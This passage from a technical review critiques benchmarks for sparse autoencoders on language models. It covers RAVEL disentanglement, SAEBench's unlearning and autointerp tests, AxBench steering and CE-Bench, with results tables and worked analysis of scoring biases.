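In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) made the comparison fairer by training the same kind of mask over neurons and over SAE latents. They tested four public SAEs for GPT-2 Small: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a standard one by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research. Apollo had trained its pair "end to end", meaning the loss also penalised changes in the language model's output and, for one of the two, changes in the activations of later layers.

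GPT-2 Small answers few geography questions correctly. Even with five worked examples in each prompt, only 40 cities with single-token names passed the filter, and Chaudhary and Geiger used only two attributes, country and continent. The table gives the disentanglement score for edits to the country, and the share of facts the model still got right when an SAE reconstructed its activation without an edit. All figures are percentages.

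| Units | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Facts kept, layer 1 | Facts kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 | 73 | 100 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 | 95 | 88 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 | 56 | 77 |
| Apollo, end to end | 54 | 44 | 67 | 84 |
| Apollo, with later layers | 59 | 44 | 1 | 83 |

Only the OpenAI SAE scored about as well as the neurons, and DAS scored far above everything else. This is disappointing for SAEs, since neurons are the tangled units they are supposed to replace. But the neurons' score of about 70 is less impressive than it looks. At layer 1, the country edit copied 89% of the neurons, which was close to replacing the whole city. It gave the right new country 96% of the time but preserved the continent only 46% of the time. Some of that 46% came from pairs of cities on the same continent, such as two European cities, where the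 correct continent is the same whatever the edit does.

Poor reconstruction explains part of the SAEs' trouble. The Bloom SAE lost nearly half of the country facts at layer 1 before anyone edited anything, so its score of 43 mixes lost knowledge with entangled knowledge. (The last row is puzzling. Plain reconstruction kept 1% of the facts at layer 1, yet edits through the same SAE gave the right country 86% of the time. The two measurements probably differed in some way that the paper does not explain.)

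### What the learned mask does to the test

SAEBench took its mask from Chaudhary and Geiger and its two-sided training from Huang and colleagues. With the mask, a good SAE won't score badly because a classifier chose the wrong latents, but the test involves a lot more supervision. Sparse probing allows k latents and SCR allows N, whereas SAEBench's settings for RAVEL don't limit how many latents the mask may copy. Training can therefore produce an edit that uses hundreds of latents, none recognisably about countries, and it can score the same as an edit that uses two.

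Chaudhary and Geiger's figures suggest that this happens. With the OpenAI SAE at layer 1, about 2.1% of the latents were active on a city, and the country edit copied 1.5%, or roughly 70% of the active ones. A high RAVEL score therefore shows that some division of the latents separates two attributes, but not that one latent holds one attribute or that anyone could find the right latents without thousands of labelled edits.

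It was never reasonable to expect one latent per attribute. In the invented example, even a perfectly tidy SAE needs a France latent and a Japan latent to move Paris to Japan. The same mask has to serve every pair of cities, and the RAVEL dataset has 158 countries, so a good mask for "country" might contain 158 latents that each make sense. An equally large mask made of fragments could get the same score. Reporting how many active latents each edit copies, as Chaudhary and Geiger did, would help tell them apart, and so would looking at a few of those latents.

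The mask may also partly explain why RAVEL favours dense SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores generally rise with L0, even beyond 400, which is far above the usual range. They suspect that a low L0 forces an SAE to pack several concepts into each latent. But having more active latents also gives the mask more to choose from, which would raise the score even if no single latent became cleaner. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with random, frozen decoder directions can do well on the test, which fits this explanation.

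Copying a few latents, like steering, can also change the answer while leaving most of the evidence for "France" in place, because "Japan" only has to become more likely than "France". Copying is a milder intervention than steering, though, because the SAE produces every copied value on a real city.

### An implementation tied to one model

In practice, RAVEL scores from SAEBench come from Gemma-2-2B. Chanin reports that the entities and prompt templates are hard-coded for that model, and so ran the test only on the two Gemma SAEs in the audit's repeat runs, leaving out those for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. The documentation, SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, makes changing the model sound easier, with one extra setting for RAVEL that identifies the relevant part of the network. It also advises using the same batch size for every SAE in a comparison, because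 mask training can otherwise give slightly different results. Chanin also had to patch the code because a newer version of the library that runs the model returns each layer's output in a different form, which crashes every RAVEL run.

Better code won't solve the problem of a model that knows few facts. Chaudhary and Geiger could make 1,600 ordered pairs from their 40 cities for each attribute, but they split the pairs at random, so the same cities appeared in training and testing. The mask can therefore learn which latents matter for those particular cities, and its score is little evidence of how well it would work on others.

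## Removing knowledge and steering text

RAVEL finds the latents to edit by training a mask on thousands of examples. SAEBench's unlearning test finds them by counting how often they fire, then measures whether suppressing them makes the model forget one subject and nothing else. A separate benchmark, AxBench, covers steering, which means strengthening a latent to bring a concept into the model's text. The unlearning test and AxBench both evaluate an SAE by a change that people might want to make to a model.

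### How SAEBench scores unlearning

The knowledge to remove comes from WMDP-bio, the biology part of a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues adapted the method from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, by Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024). It has five steps:

1. Run the SAE on a "forget" corpus of biology texts and a "retain" corpus of Wikipedia articles, and record the share of tokens on which each latent fires.
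2. Discard every latent that fires on more than a set share of the retain tokens, either 0.1% or 1%.
3. From the rest, select the 10 or 20 latents that fire most often on the forget corpus.
4. Whenever a selected latent fires, replace its activation with a fixed negative number: −25, −50, −100 or −200.
5. Test the model on WMDP-bio and on four unrelated subjects (US history, geography, computer science and human ageing) from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions.

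Three invented latents show how the selection works:

| Latent (invented) | Forget tokens | Retain tokens | 1% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 3% | Discard | Discard |
| Viruses | 4% | 0.2% | Keep | Discard |
| Mutations | 2% | 0.05% | Keep | Keep |

The citation latent fires most often on biology papers, but suppressing it would also affect many other texts. The stricter limit also excludes the virus latent, which protects other knowledge but may leave too few latents to suppress.

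The two limits, two numbers of latents and four clamp values give 16 runs per SAE. SAEBench drops runs with MMLU accuracy of 99% or less and takes the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the rest. The score is 1 minus that accuracy, so higher is better.

Both accuracies cover only questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, and a model that always picks "A" is right in 6 of the 24 orders. If correct guesses counted, a clamp could lower the score by disturbing them, without removing any knowledge. The filter excludes many questions. In the study by Farrell and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2B (an older model than Gemma-2-2B) answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly, but only 172 in every order. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) kept 522 biology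 questions and 305 MMLU questions for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B.

Scores are low. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study of training data, reports scores of 0.168 and 0.084 for two Gemma-2-2B SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. Even in the best run for the better SAE, the model answered 83% of the biology questions correctly.

### The best run of sixteen

Trying several settings makes sense because activation sizes differ between SAEs, so a clamp of −50 may be drastic for one and negligible for another. But SAEBench picks the best run and reports its score on the same questions, which favours settings that did well by chance. Suppose all 16 runs have a true accuracy of 0.90 and each measurement is independently off by about 0.01. The lowest of the 16 measurements will then average about 0.88, and the SAE will score about 0.12 instead of 0.10. Real runs share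 their questions, so their errors are correlated and this effect should be smaller.

The 99% rule adds another source of luck. With 305 MMLU questions, a run passes with three wrong answers but fails with four. The harshest clamps tend to remove the most biology knowledge and do the most damage elsewhere, so one borderline history question can decide whether an SAE's strongest result counts. Choosing the setting on half the questions and reporting the score on the other half would remove much of this bias.

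The unlearning score also depends entirely on WMDP-bio, because Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B performed well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets. Chanin's 2026 audit doesn't estimate the score's noise. Chanin left the test out on the grounds that it needs a chat model, while the others use base models.

### What clamping does to the model

Farrell and colleagues started with a single latent at layer 9 of Gemma-2B, which fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. When asked a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model gave the right answer, A, with a probability above 0.99. Setting the latent to zero or −5 made no noticeable difference. Between −10 and −15 the probability of A began to fall, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong answer, C, with a probability above 0.99. Accuracy on the MMLU questions did not drop until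 the value went below −30.

The latent's highest natural activation on the biology corpus was 10.88, so the effective clamp was nearly twice as large and opposite in sign. This puts the model in a state the SAE would never produce by itself. "Unlearning" also overstates the effect, because a model that confidently picks C has replaced one answer with another. The clamp worked in 19 of the 24 possible orders of that question's answer choices. For other latents and questions, it worked in 2 to 24 orders.

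They then clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights, without using an SAE, to distort its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on Wikipedia text. The two methods reached similar levels of unlearning, but the SAE method hurt performance more on the unrelated MMLU subjects. On ordinary web text, the SAE method seemed to raise the model's prediction loss less than RMU did. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAE unlearning would need a large change in either SAE training or the intervention method to succeed.

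A control experiment by Farrell and colleagues casts some doubt on what the clamp measures. They kept the chosen latents' encoders as detectors but, whenever one fired, pushed along the decoder direction of a randomly chosen latent instead. On Gemma-2-2B, this unlearned much less and raised the loss on web text, so the specific directions mattered. On Gemma-2B, it worked as well as the original method, so the SAE may have only detected biology, with any large push then enough to spoil the answer.

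### A better rule for the same kind of SAE

Muhamed and colleagues changed the intervention and got a very different result with a public Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, ranks latents by their average squared activation, so strong firing counts for more than frequent firing. It also measures the share of tokens in the whole prompt that activate any selected latent, and clamps all the selected latents at every token only if that share is higher than on 95% of the retain texts.

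| Method | WMDP-bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The last result is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Each row is the best of many settings, chosen with the same 99% rule, so all three figures somewhat overstate how well the methods work, but luck is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap between two ways of using SAE latents. SAEBench uses the older method, so a low unlearning score may reflect the method as much as the SAE. The new method also succeeds partly by recognising biology prompts, which is a detection task. A model that does not use its knowledge when a prompt looks suspicious still has that knowledge, and none of these SAE methods changes the model's weights.

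The SAE's dictionary size can also affect how selectively it removes knowledge. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) fine-tuned four models on profiles of fictional authors, then suppressed the latents most specific to one author. They measured selectivity as the rise in the model's loss on that author divided by the rise on the others. Increasing the dictionary from 4,000 to 64,000 latents raised selectivity from 1.08 to 5.52 on GPT-2 Large and from 3.08 to 6.06 on Llama-3.2-1B, but lowered it slightly on GPT-2 Small, from 2.34 to 2.03.

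The ratio can be high even when both losses barely rise, so a high ratio doesn't show that the model forgot the author. The suppressed reconstruction also replaces the original activation, so any reconstruction error raises both losses and pulls the ratio towards 1. Some of the benefit of wider SAEs could therefore come from better reconstruction. Hatua and colleagues offer another explanation, that in the three larger models, wider SAEs had less overlap between the latents active on the forgotten author and those active on the rest.

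### AxBench and its baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench* to compare SAEs with other ways of controlling a model. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two each in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a supposedly matching latent. They used GPT-4o-mini to help produce 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

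The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method must tell texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, including some that use a related word in a different sense. In steering, the model answers everyday instructions while the method tries to work the concept into the answer. For an SAE, this means adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream. A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

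$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, while a fluent and relevant answer that never mentions the concept gets nothing. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions per concept and scored the best one on five others, which avoids the bias in SAEBench's sweep.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
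|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a small trained update to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive on either task. For steering, telling the model to include the concept scored more than five times as high as using an SAE latent. Using the difference between class averages, which takes almost no computation, also worked better.

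The two SAE rows use the same SAEs. Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the shortfall in detection came from poor descriptions, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. (The detection task may also be fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.) But the latents chosen this way were no better at steering. The gap was even wider for the linear probe, which had almost the best detection score and the second-worst steering score in the comparison behind the table. Choosing a latent by what activates it seems to be the wrong approach for steering.

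### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) developed this explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They distinguish input latents, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output latents, which make particular words more likely. One latent at layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model activates on the word "primary". Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", and lower strengths did nothing useful. Steering with a latent at layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

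To find output latents, they project each decoder direction onto the vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it most promotes. They then strengthen the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens. With $r$ for its rank among the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary and $p$ for its probability, the output score is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p .$$

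A score near 1 means the latent almost forces the expected word. Most latents scored high as input latents or as output latents, but not both. Input latents were common in the first half of the network and output latents in the last third.

Arad and colleagues applied this filter to the AxBench concepts for Gemma-2-9B:

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
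| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But at layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 in a rerun without the filter, and the filter added only 0.083 more. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused the initial rise. At layer 20, the filter accounts for most of the gain.

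A larger problem is that the comparison with other methods uses different sets of concepts. The filter discards some latents and their concepts, while the baselines' averages still cover all 500. The remaining concepts each have a latent that strongly promotes a recognisable word, and they may well be easier for every method. The experiment is good evidence that some latents steer much better than others and that a test that takes little compute can identify the better ones, but it doesn't show that an SAE can steer towards an arbitrary concept as well as LoRA can.

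### Steering results from 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with human-written labels. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched each latent to the user-chosen tag that best fitted the posts on which it often fired. They filtered the latents by output score and kept the 50 best matches per site. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA, though still below prompting. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which suggests that much of the performance came from accurate labels.

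Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. They say AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it for every concept, so separate tuning is unlikely to explain the improvement. As with the output-score filter, the concepts tested all have a good latent. Prompting also scored higher on them, probably because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many Neuronpedia descriptions. The judge also made errors, sometimes giving a concept score of 0 to answers that plainly contained the concept.

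The LoRA baseline on AxBench has improved since 2025. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 with Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 for that model in the original benchmark. An SAE that matches the 2025 score is therefore still well behind a carefully tuned LoRA.

Other work from 2026 tries to make the choice of latent more reliable. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering, and that adding related latents split from the same concept can help. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) predict how hard a latent will be to steer from how closely other decoder directions surround it. The correlation reached about 0.55 in magnitude, so the prediction can narrow the search, but the latents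 still need to be tested.

### A lower bound on the SAE

An SAE with 16,000 latents has 16,000 candidates for steering, and AxBench tests one per concept. SAEBench's unlearning test uses at most 20 at a time. If the chosen latents fail, others may work better, so a poor result is only a lower bound on what the SAE could do. A good result on held-out data is stronger evidence because it shows that at least one choice works.

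The distinction matters less to someone who wants to control a model today, because a latent is useless if nobody can find it, and prompting requires no search. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this and call steering with latents "controlled damage", more useful for checking what a latent does than for running a product.

The way latents are chosen strongly affects how SAEs rank. Suppose one SAE has 15 latents for hazardous biology and another has 60 narrower ones, equally well separated from everything else. With a limit of 20, the unlearning test can suppress all of the first SAE's biology latents but only a third of the second's. In AxBench, the SAE with better descriptions could score higher even if both had identical latents. A fair comparison on these tasks would test both SAEs on the same concepts, search for latents equally thoroughly in each, and use fresh questions for the final score.

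## Asking a language model to explain latents

In AxBench, SAE latents were poor detectors largely because their automatic descriptions were poor. SAEBench's automated interpretability test (autointerp) scores such descriptions. One language model reads texts that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A language model judge then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent. If the judge predicts well, the latent follows a pattern that can be put into words.

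### From examples to a score

Karvonen and colleagues run the SAE on 2 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and sample 1,000 latents that are not dead. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, does the describing and the judging. For each latent, the test works like this:

1. Collect the texts with the latent's highest activations, and draw some others with a probability proportional to activation.
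2. Highlight the tokens on which the latent fires, and ask the model for a description.
3. Assemble 14 new texts without highlighting: 10 random ones, 2 with the highest activations and 2 drawn in proportion to activation.
4. Shuffle them, and ask the judge which ones should activate the latent, given only the description.
5. Record the share of the 14 answers that are right.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which uses the SAEBench score, writes the last step as

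$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y_m = y_m\bigr],$$

where $y_m$ is 1 if the latent fires on text $m$ and 0 if not, $\hat y_m$ is the judge's prediction, and $M$ is 14 here. Suppose the description is "rowing and rowing boats", and the latent fires on texts 3, 7, 12 and 14. If the judge picks 3, 7, 9 and 12, it is wrong about texts 9 and 14 and right about the other twelve, so the latent scores 12/14, or 0.86.

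### A floor at 0.71

That 0.86 is less impressive than it looks. Most latents are silent on most text. If a latent is silent on all ten random texts, a judge that ignores the description and always answers "no" gets 10/14, or 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues do not give this figure, but it follows from their design if the score is plain accuracy. The same arithmetic gives the scores of some other judges:

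| Judge's answers | Active texts found, of 4 | False alarms, of 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 4 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Four texts picked at random (average) | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.59 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Only the two strongest texts | 2 | 0 | 0.86 |
| All the active texts and two others | 4 | 2 | 0.86 |
| All correct | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

A score below 0.71 means that the judge would have done better without reading the description, so the useful part of the scale runs from 0.71 to 1. Rescaling this range to run from 0 to 1 turns a score $s$ into $3.5s - 2.5$, so 0.80 becomes 0.30 and 0.85 becomes about 0.48. A gap of 0.02 between two SAEs on the original scale covers 7% of the useful range.

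Different SAEs can also have the same average score over latents. An SAE would average 0.86 if half its latents had perfect descriptions and the other half got only "no" answers. It would also average 0.86 if every description matched exactly half of the active texts. A researcher who wanted to read latents by hand would probably prefer the first SAE.

Always answering "no" scores worse when latents fire often. A latent that fires on 1% of tokens, scattered at random, would fire at least once in about 72% of texts of 128 tokens, the context length that Karvonen and colleagues list. Most of the "random" texts would then be active, and "no" would be the wrong answer for them. Dense SAEs have many more such latents than sparse ones, so comparing autointerp scores at very different L0 values is risky.

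### Agreement with human ratings

SAEBench's test closely resembles one of the scores in Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They wanted a cheaper alternative to simulation, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 to explain neurons. In simulation, a model predicts the activation strength at every token. For the detection score, the model judges only whether a whole text activates the latent. For the fuzzing score, it sees texts with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlighting is correct. Both scores cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

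To check the scores, human raters judged how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 texts, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation). The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Karvonen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a language model's judgements correlate with human ones. The study is fair support for that claim, but SAEBench uses detection, which agreed with the human ratings less well than fuzzing did. With only 81 descriptions, the true correlation for detection could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 0.7.

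The two tests also use different texts. Paulo and colleagues scored each latent on 100 active and 100 inactive texts, with the active ones drawn equally from each tenth of the latent's activation range. A random description scored 0.51 on this balanced test, which left nearly half the scale for better descriptions. In SAEBench, two of the four active texts are the strongest available and the other two tend to have strong activations, so weak activations have little effect on the score. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples were too narrow and missed many weaker activations, and they warned that a test on strong examples would not reveal this.

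Detection and fuzzing each miss some faults in a description that the other test reveals. One latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B activates on words such as "is" in sentences like "This is needed because". Its description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The description identified the right tokens but fitted almost any English text, so the judge couldn't pick out the texts that would activate the latent. A description that names the right topic but the wrong words can score well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

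Both scores underrate a latent whose role is clearer from its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the texts that activate it have little in common except that such a word is likely to come next. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to explain by their effects. Latents best explained this way are much like the output latents that Arad and colleagues found useful for steering, and autointerp probably undervalues them.

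### Why the score separates architectures poorly

Karvonen and colleagues write that researchers struggled to find statistically significant differences between SAE designs in earlier autointerp evaluations. They cite the Gated SAE paper and an Anthropic comparison from August 2024, in which most designs did about equally well and all beat the standard ReLU SAE.

They don't explain why, but the spread of scores within a single SAE is probably part of the reason. For the main SAE studied by Paulo and colleagues, the middle half of the latents had detection scores between 0.63 and 0.85, while the medians for their SAEs of 131,000 and 16,000 latents on the same model were only 0.04 apart. If scores vary this much, the smallest difference that a comparison can reliably detect is about 0.05 with 100 latents per SAE and about 0.015 with SAEBench's 1,000. These estimates account only for the random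 sampling of latents, and the judge's answers can also change between runs.

A larger sample won't separate the designs if they really are similar on this test. All of them may learn latents whose strongest activations are easy to describe, and differ mainly in the weak activations and missing cases that SAEBench's 14 texts rarely include. SAEs trained on a language model with random weights score only slightly lower than those trained on a language model with trained weights, which also suggests that the test is easy to score well on.

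### Latents against neurons

Karvonen and colleagues ran autointerp on three alternatives to SAE latents, which were the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers (MLP neurons), principal components, and single coordinates of the residual stream. Gemma Scope SAEs scored significantly higher than all three. The researchers call the residual-stream coordinates "a notably weak baseline", for the same reason they were easy to beat in sparse probing. Neurons are a more serious baseline because the model itself computes with them and they require no extra training.

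Paulo and colleagues had found a similar gap. Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token as firing. The table gives median scores.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Neurons, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAE latents, Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Neurons, Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
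| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

On Llama, a neuron's description was barely better than a random one. This fitted the usual view that neurons are polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was largely mistaken. Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's 2023 project, recalls that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) had one main job, and another 7% or so had two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

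A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to autointerp. (Curt Tigges is also one of SAEBench's lead authors.) AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a text, when the alternatives were random texts. As with SAEBench, accuracy against random texts depends on the mix of texts and is weak evidence of accuracy on near misses, so the 95% should not be compared directly with the medians in the table.

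Describing only a neuron's inputs may make it seem to represent more unrelated concepts than it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts seem unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Across the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

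Some learned units also appear to duplicate individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 public transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. In late layers, a substantial fraction of the active units closely matched single neurons in both their input and output weights. The other units varied more between training runs.

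These claims are disputed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. A forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested a related finding by Tigges and colleagues, that zeroing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. For the same rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. But the largest model has more neurons and still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so there may be too many to read even if each one is readable.

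The recent studies make a low autointerp score weaker evidence that a neuron is uninterpretable, but they don't overturn SAEBench's comparison, which gave latents and neurons the same describer and judge. They used newer models, better descriptions and, in places, only strong activations, and any of these could raise a neuron's score. The same changes might also raise the scores of SAE latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends comparing new methods of this kind with neurons, which for autointerp means describing both equally carefully.

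### CE-Bench and its contrasting stories

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) tried to remove the describer and the judge. They built *CE-Bench* from 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects, and GPT-4.1 wrote the stories in advance. One story in each pair presents the subject in an extreme form and the other its opposite. For "computer", the first story is about an Apex Computer that maps the world's weather and designs molecules, and the second is about a Null Device that can't add two numbers.

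The benchmark runs both stories through the language model and the SAE and averages each latent's activation over the tokens. Call the averages for latent $i$ in the two stories $V_{1,i}$ and $V_{2,i}$. The contrastive and independence scores are

$$C = \max_i \bigl|V_{1,i} - V_{2,i}\bigr|, \qquad I = \max_i \bigl|(V_{1,i} + V_{2,i}) - \mu_i\bigr|,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average of $V_{1,i} + V_{2,i}$ over all 5,000 pairs. Suppose a latent for computing power averages 6 on the Apex story, 1 on the Null Device story, and 0.5 for the two stories combined across the dataset. Its difference is 5 and its deviation from the dataset average is 6.5. If no other latent exceeds these values, they are the SAE's scores for the pair. The final score is $C + I - 0.25S$, where $S$ is called sparsity but seems to be higher for SAEs with more active latents.

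(Gulko and colleagues also rescale the differences to a common range before taking the maximum. They don't specify the range, and rescaling across the latents for a single pair would make every maximum 1.)

Gulko and colleagues compared CE-Bench with SAEBench's interpretability scores on 48 SAEs. Without the sparsity term, the rank correlation was 0.55. With it, the correlation rose to 0.71, and the two benchmarks ordered 77% of SAE pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. However, they chose the term's weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement, apparently on the same 48 SAEs, so the correlation would probably be lower on new ones. The sparsity term alone may also account for much of the agreement, since Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often helps interpretability. A ranking by L0 alone would have been a useful baseline.

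CE-Bench takes the maximum over latents, so a single latent determines each score for each pair. This choice is understandable, because averaging over all latents lowered the correlation to 0.58. But it means CE-Bench tests whether an SAE has some latent that reacts strongly to a contrast. That latent could also fire on unrelated subjects, and the procedure doesn't check whether a person could describe it.

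Gulko and colleagues left Matryoshka SAEs out of the comparison because they had no SAEBench interpretability scores for them. They call those scores "ground truth", which overstates the reliability of a small language model's guesses on 14 texts. They acknowledge that synthetic stories cover a narrow range of language and may favour SAEs that pick up GPT-4's style. They recommend CE-Bench only as a low-compute filter while an SAE is in development, with several other metrics for the final evaluation.

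## How the architectures compare across the suite

Karvonen and colleagues trained 126 SAEs for each of two language models, covering seven architectures, three widths and six target L0 values. All used the same 500 million tokens, batch size and learning rate. The four architectures that control sparsity with a penalty can miss their L0 targets, so comparing whole curves of score against L0 is safer than comparing SAEs with the same nominal target.

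The SAEBench paper presents its scores as plots, so exact values for four of the architectures come from an October 2026 study, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. The study trained its own SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using SAEBench's training settings but text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, instead of the Pile. It is also a useful check because a separate group ran it, and two of SAEBench's authors, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, helped develop the Matryoshka SAE, which does best in their comparison.

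### Results at a width of 65,000

The table gives the 2026 scores for SAEs with 65,000 latents, 500 million training tokens and an L0 of about 80. The sparsest ReLU SAE of that width had an L0 of 107. Higher scores are better on every test, and the absorption row shows 1 minus absorption.

| Test | ReLU | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
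| Absorption | 0.482 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.980 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.776 | 0.731 | 0.718 | 0.782 |
| Autointerp | 0.844 | 0.831 | 0.813 | 0.820 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.146 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.433 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.091 |
| RAVEL | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.582 | 0.607 |
| Unlearning | 0.030 | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.062 |

Karvonen and colleagues report that, among their own SAEs, the Matryoshka SAE leads on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, mainly at an L0 between 40 and 200. On their project page, they describe it a little more cautiously as "near best" on sparse probing. Above an L0 of 200, it often loses its lead.

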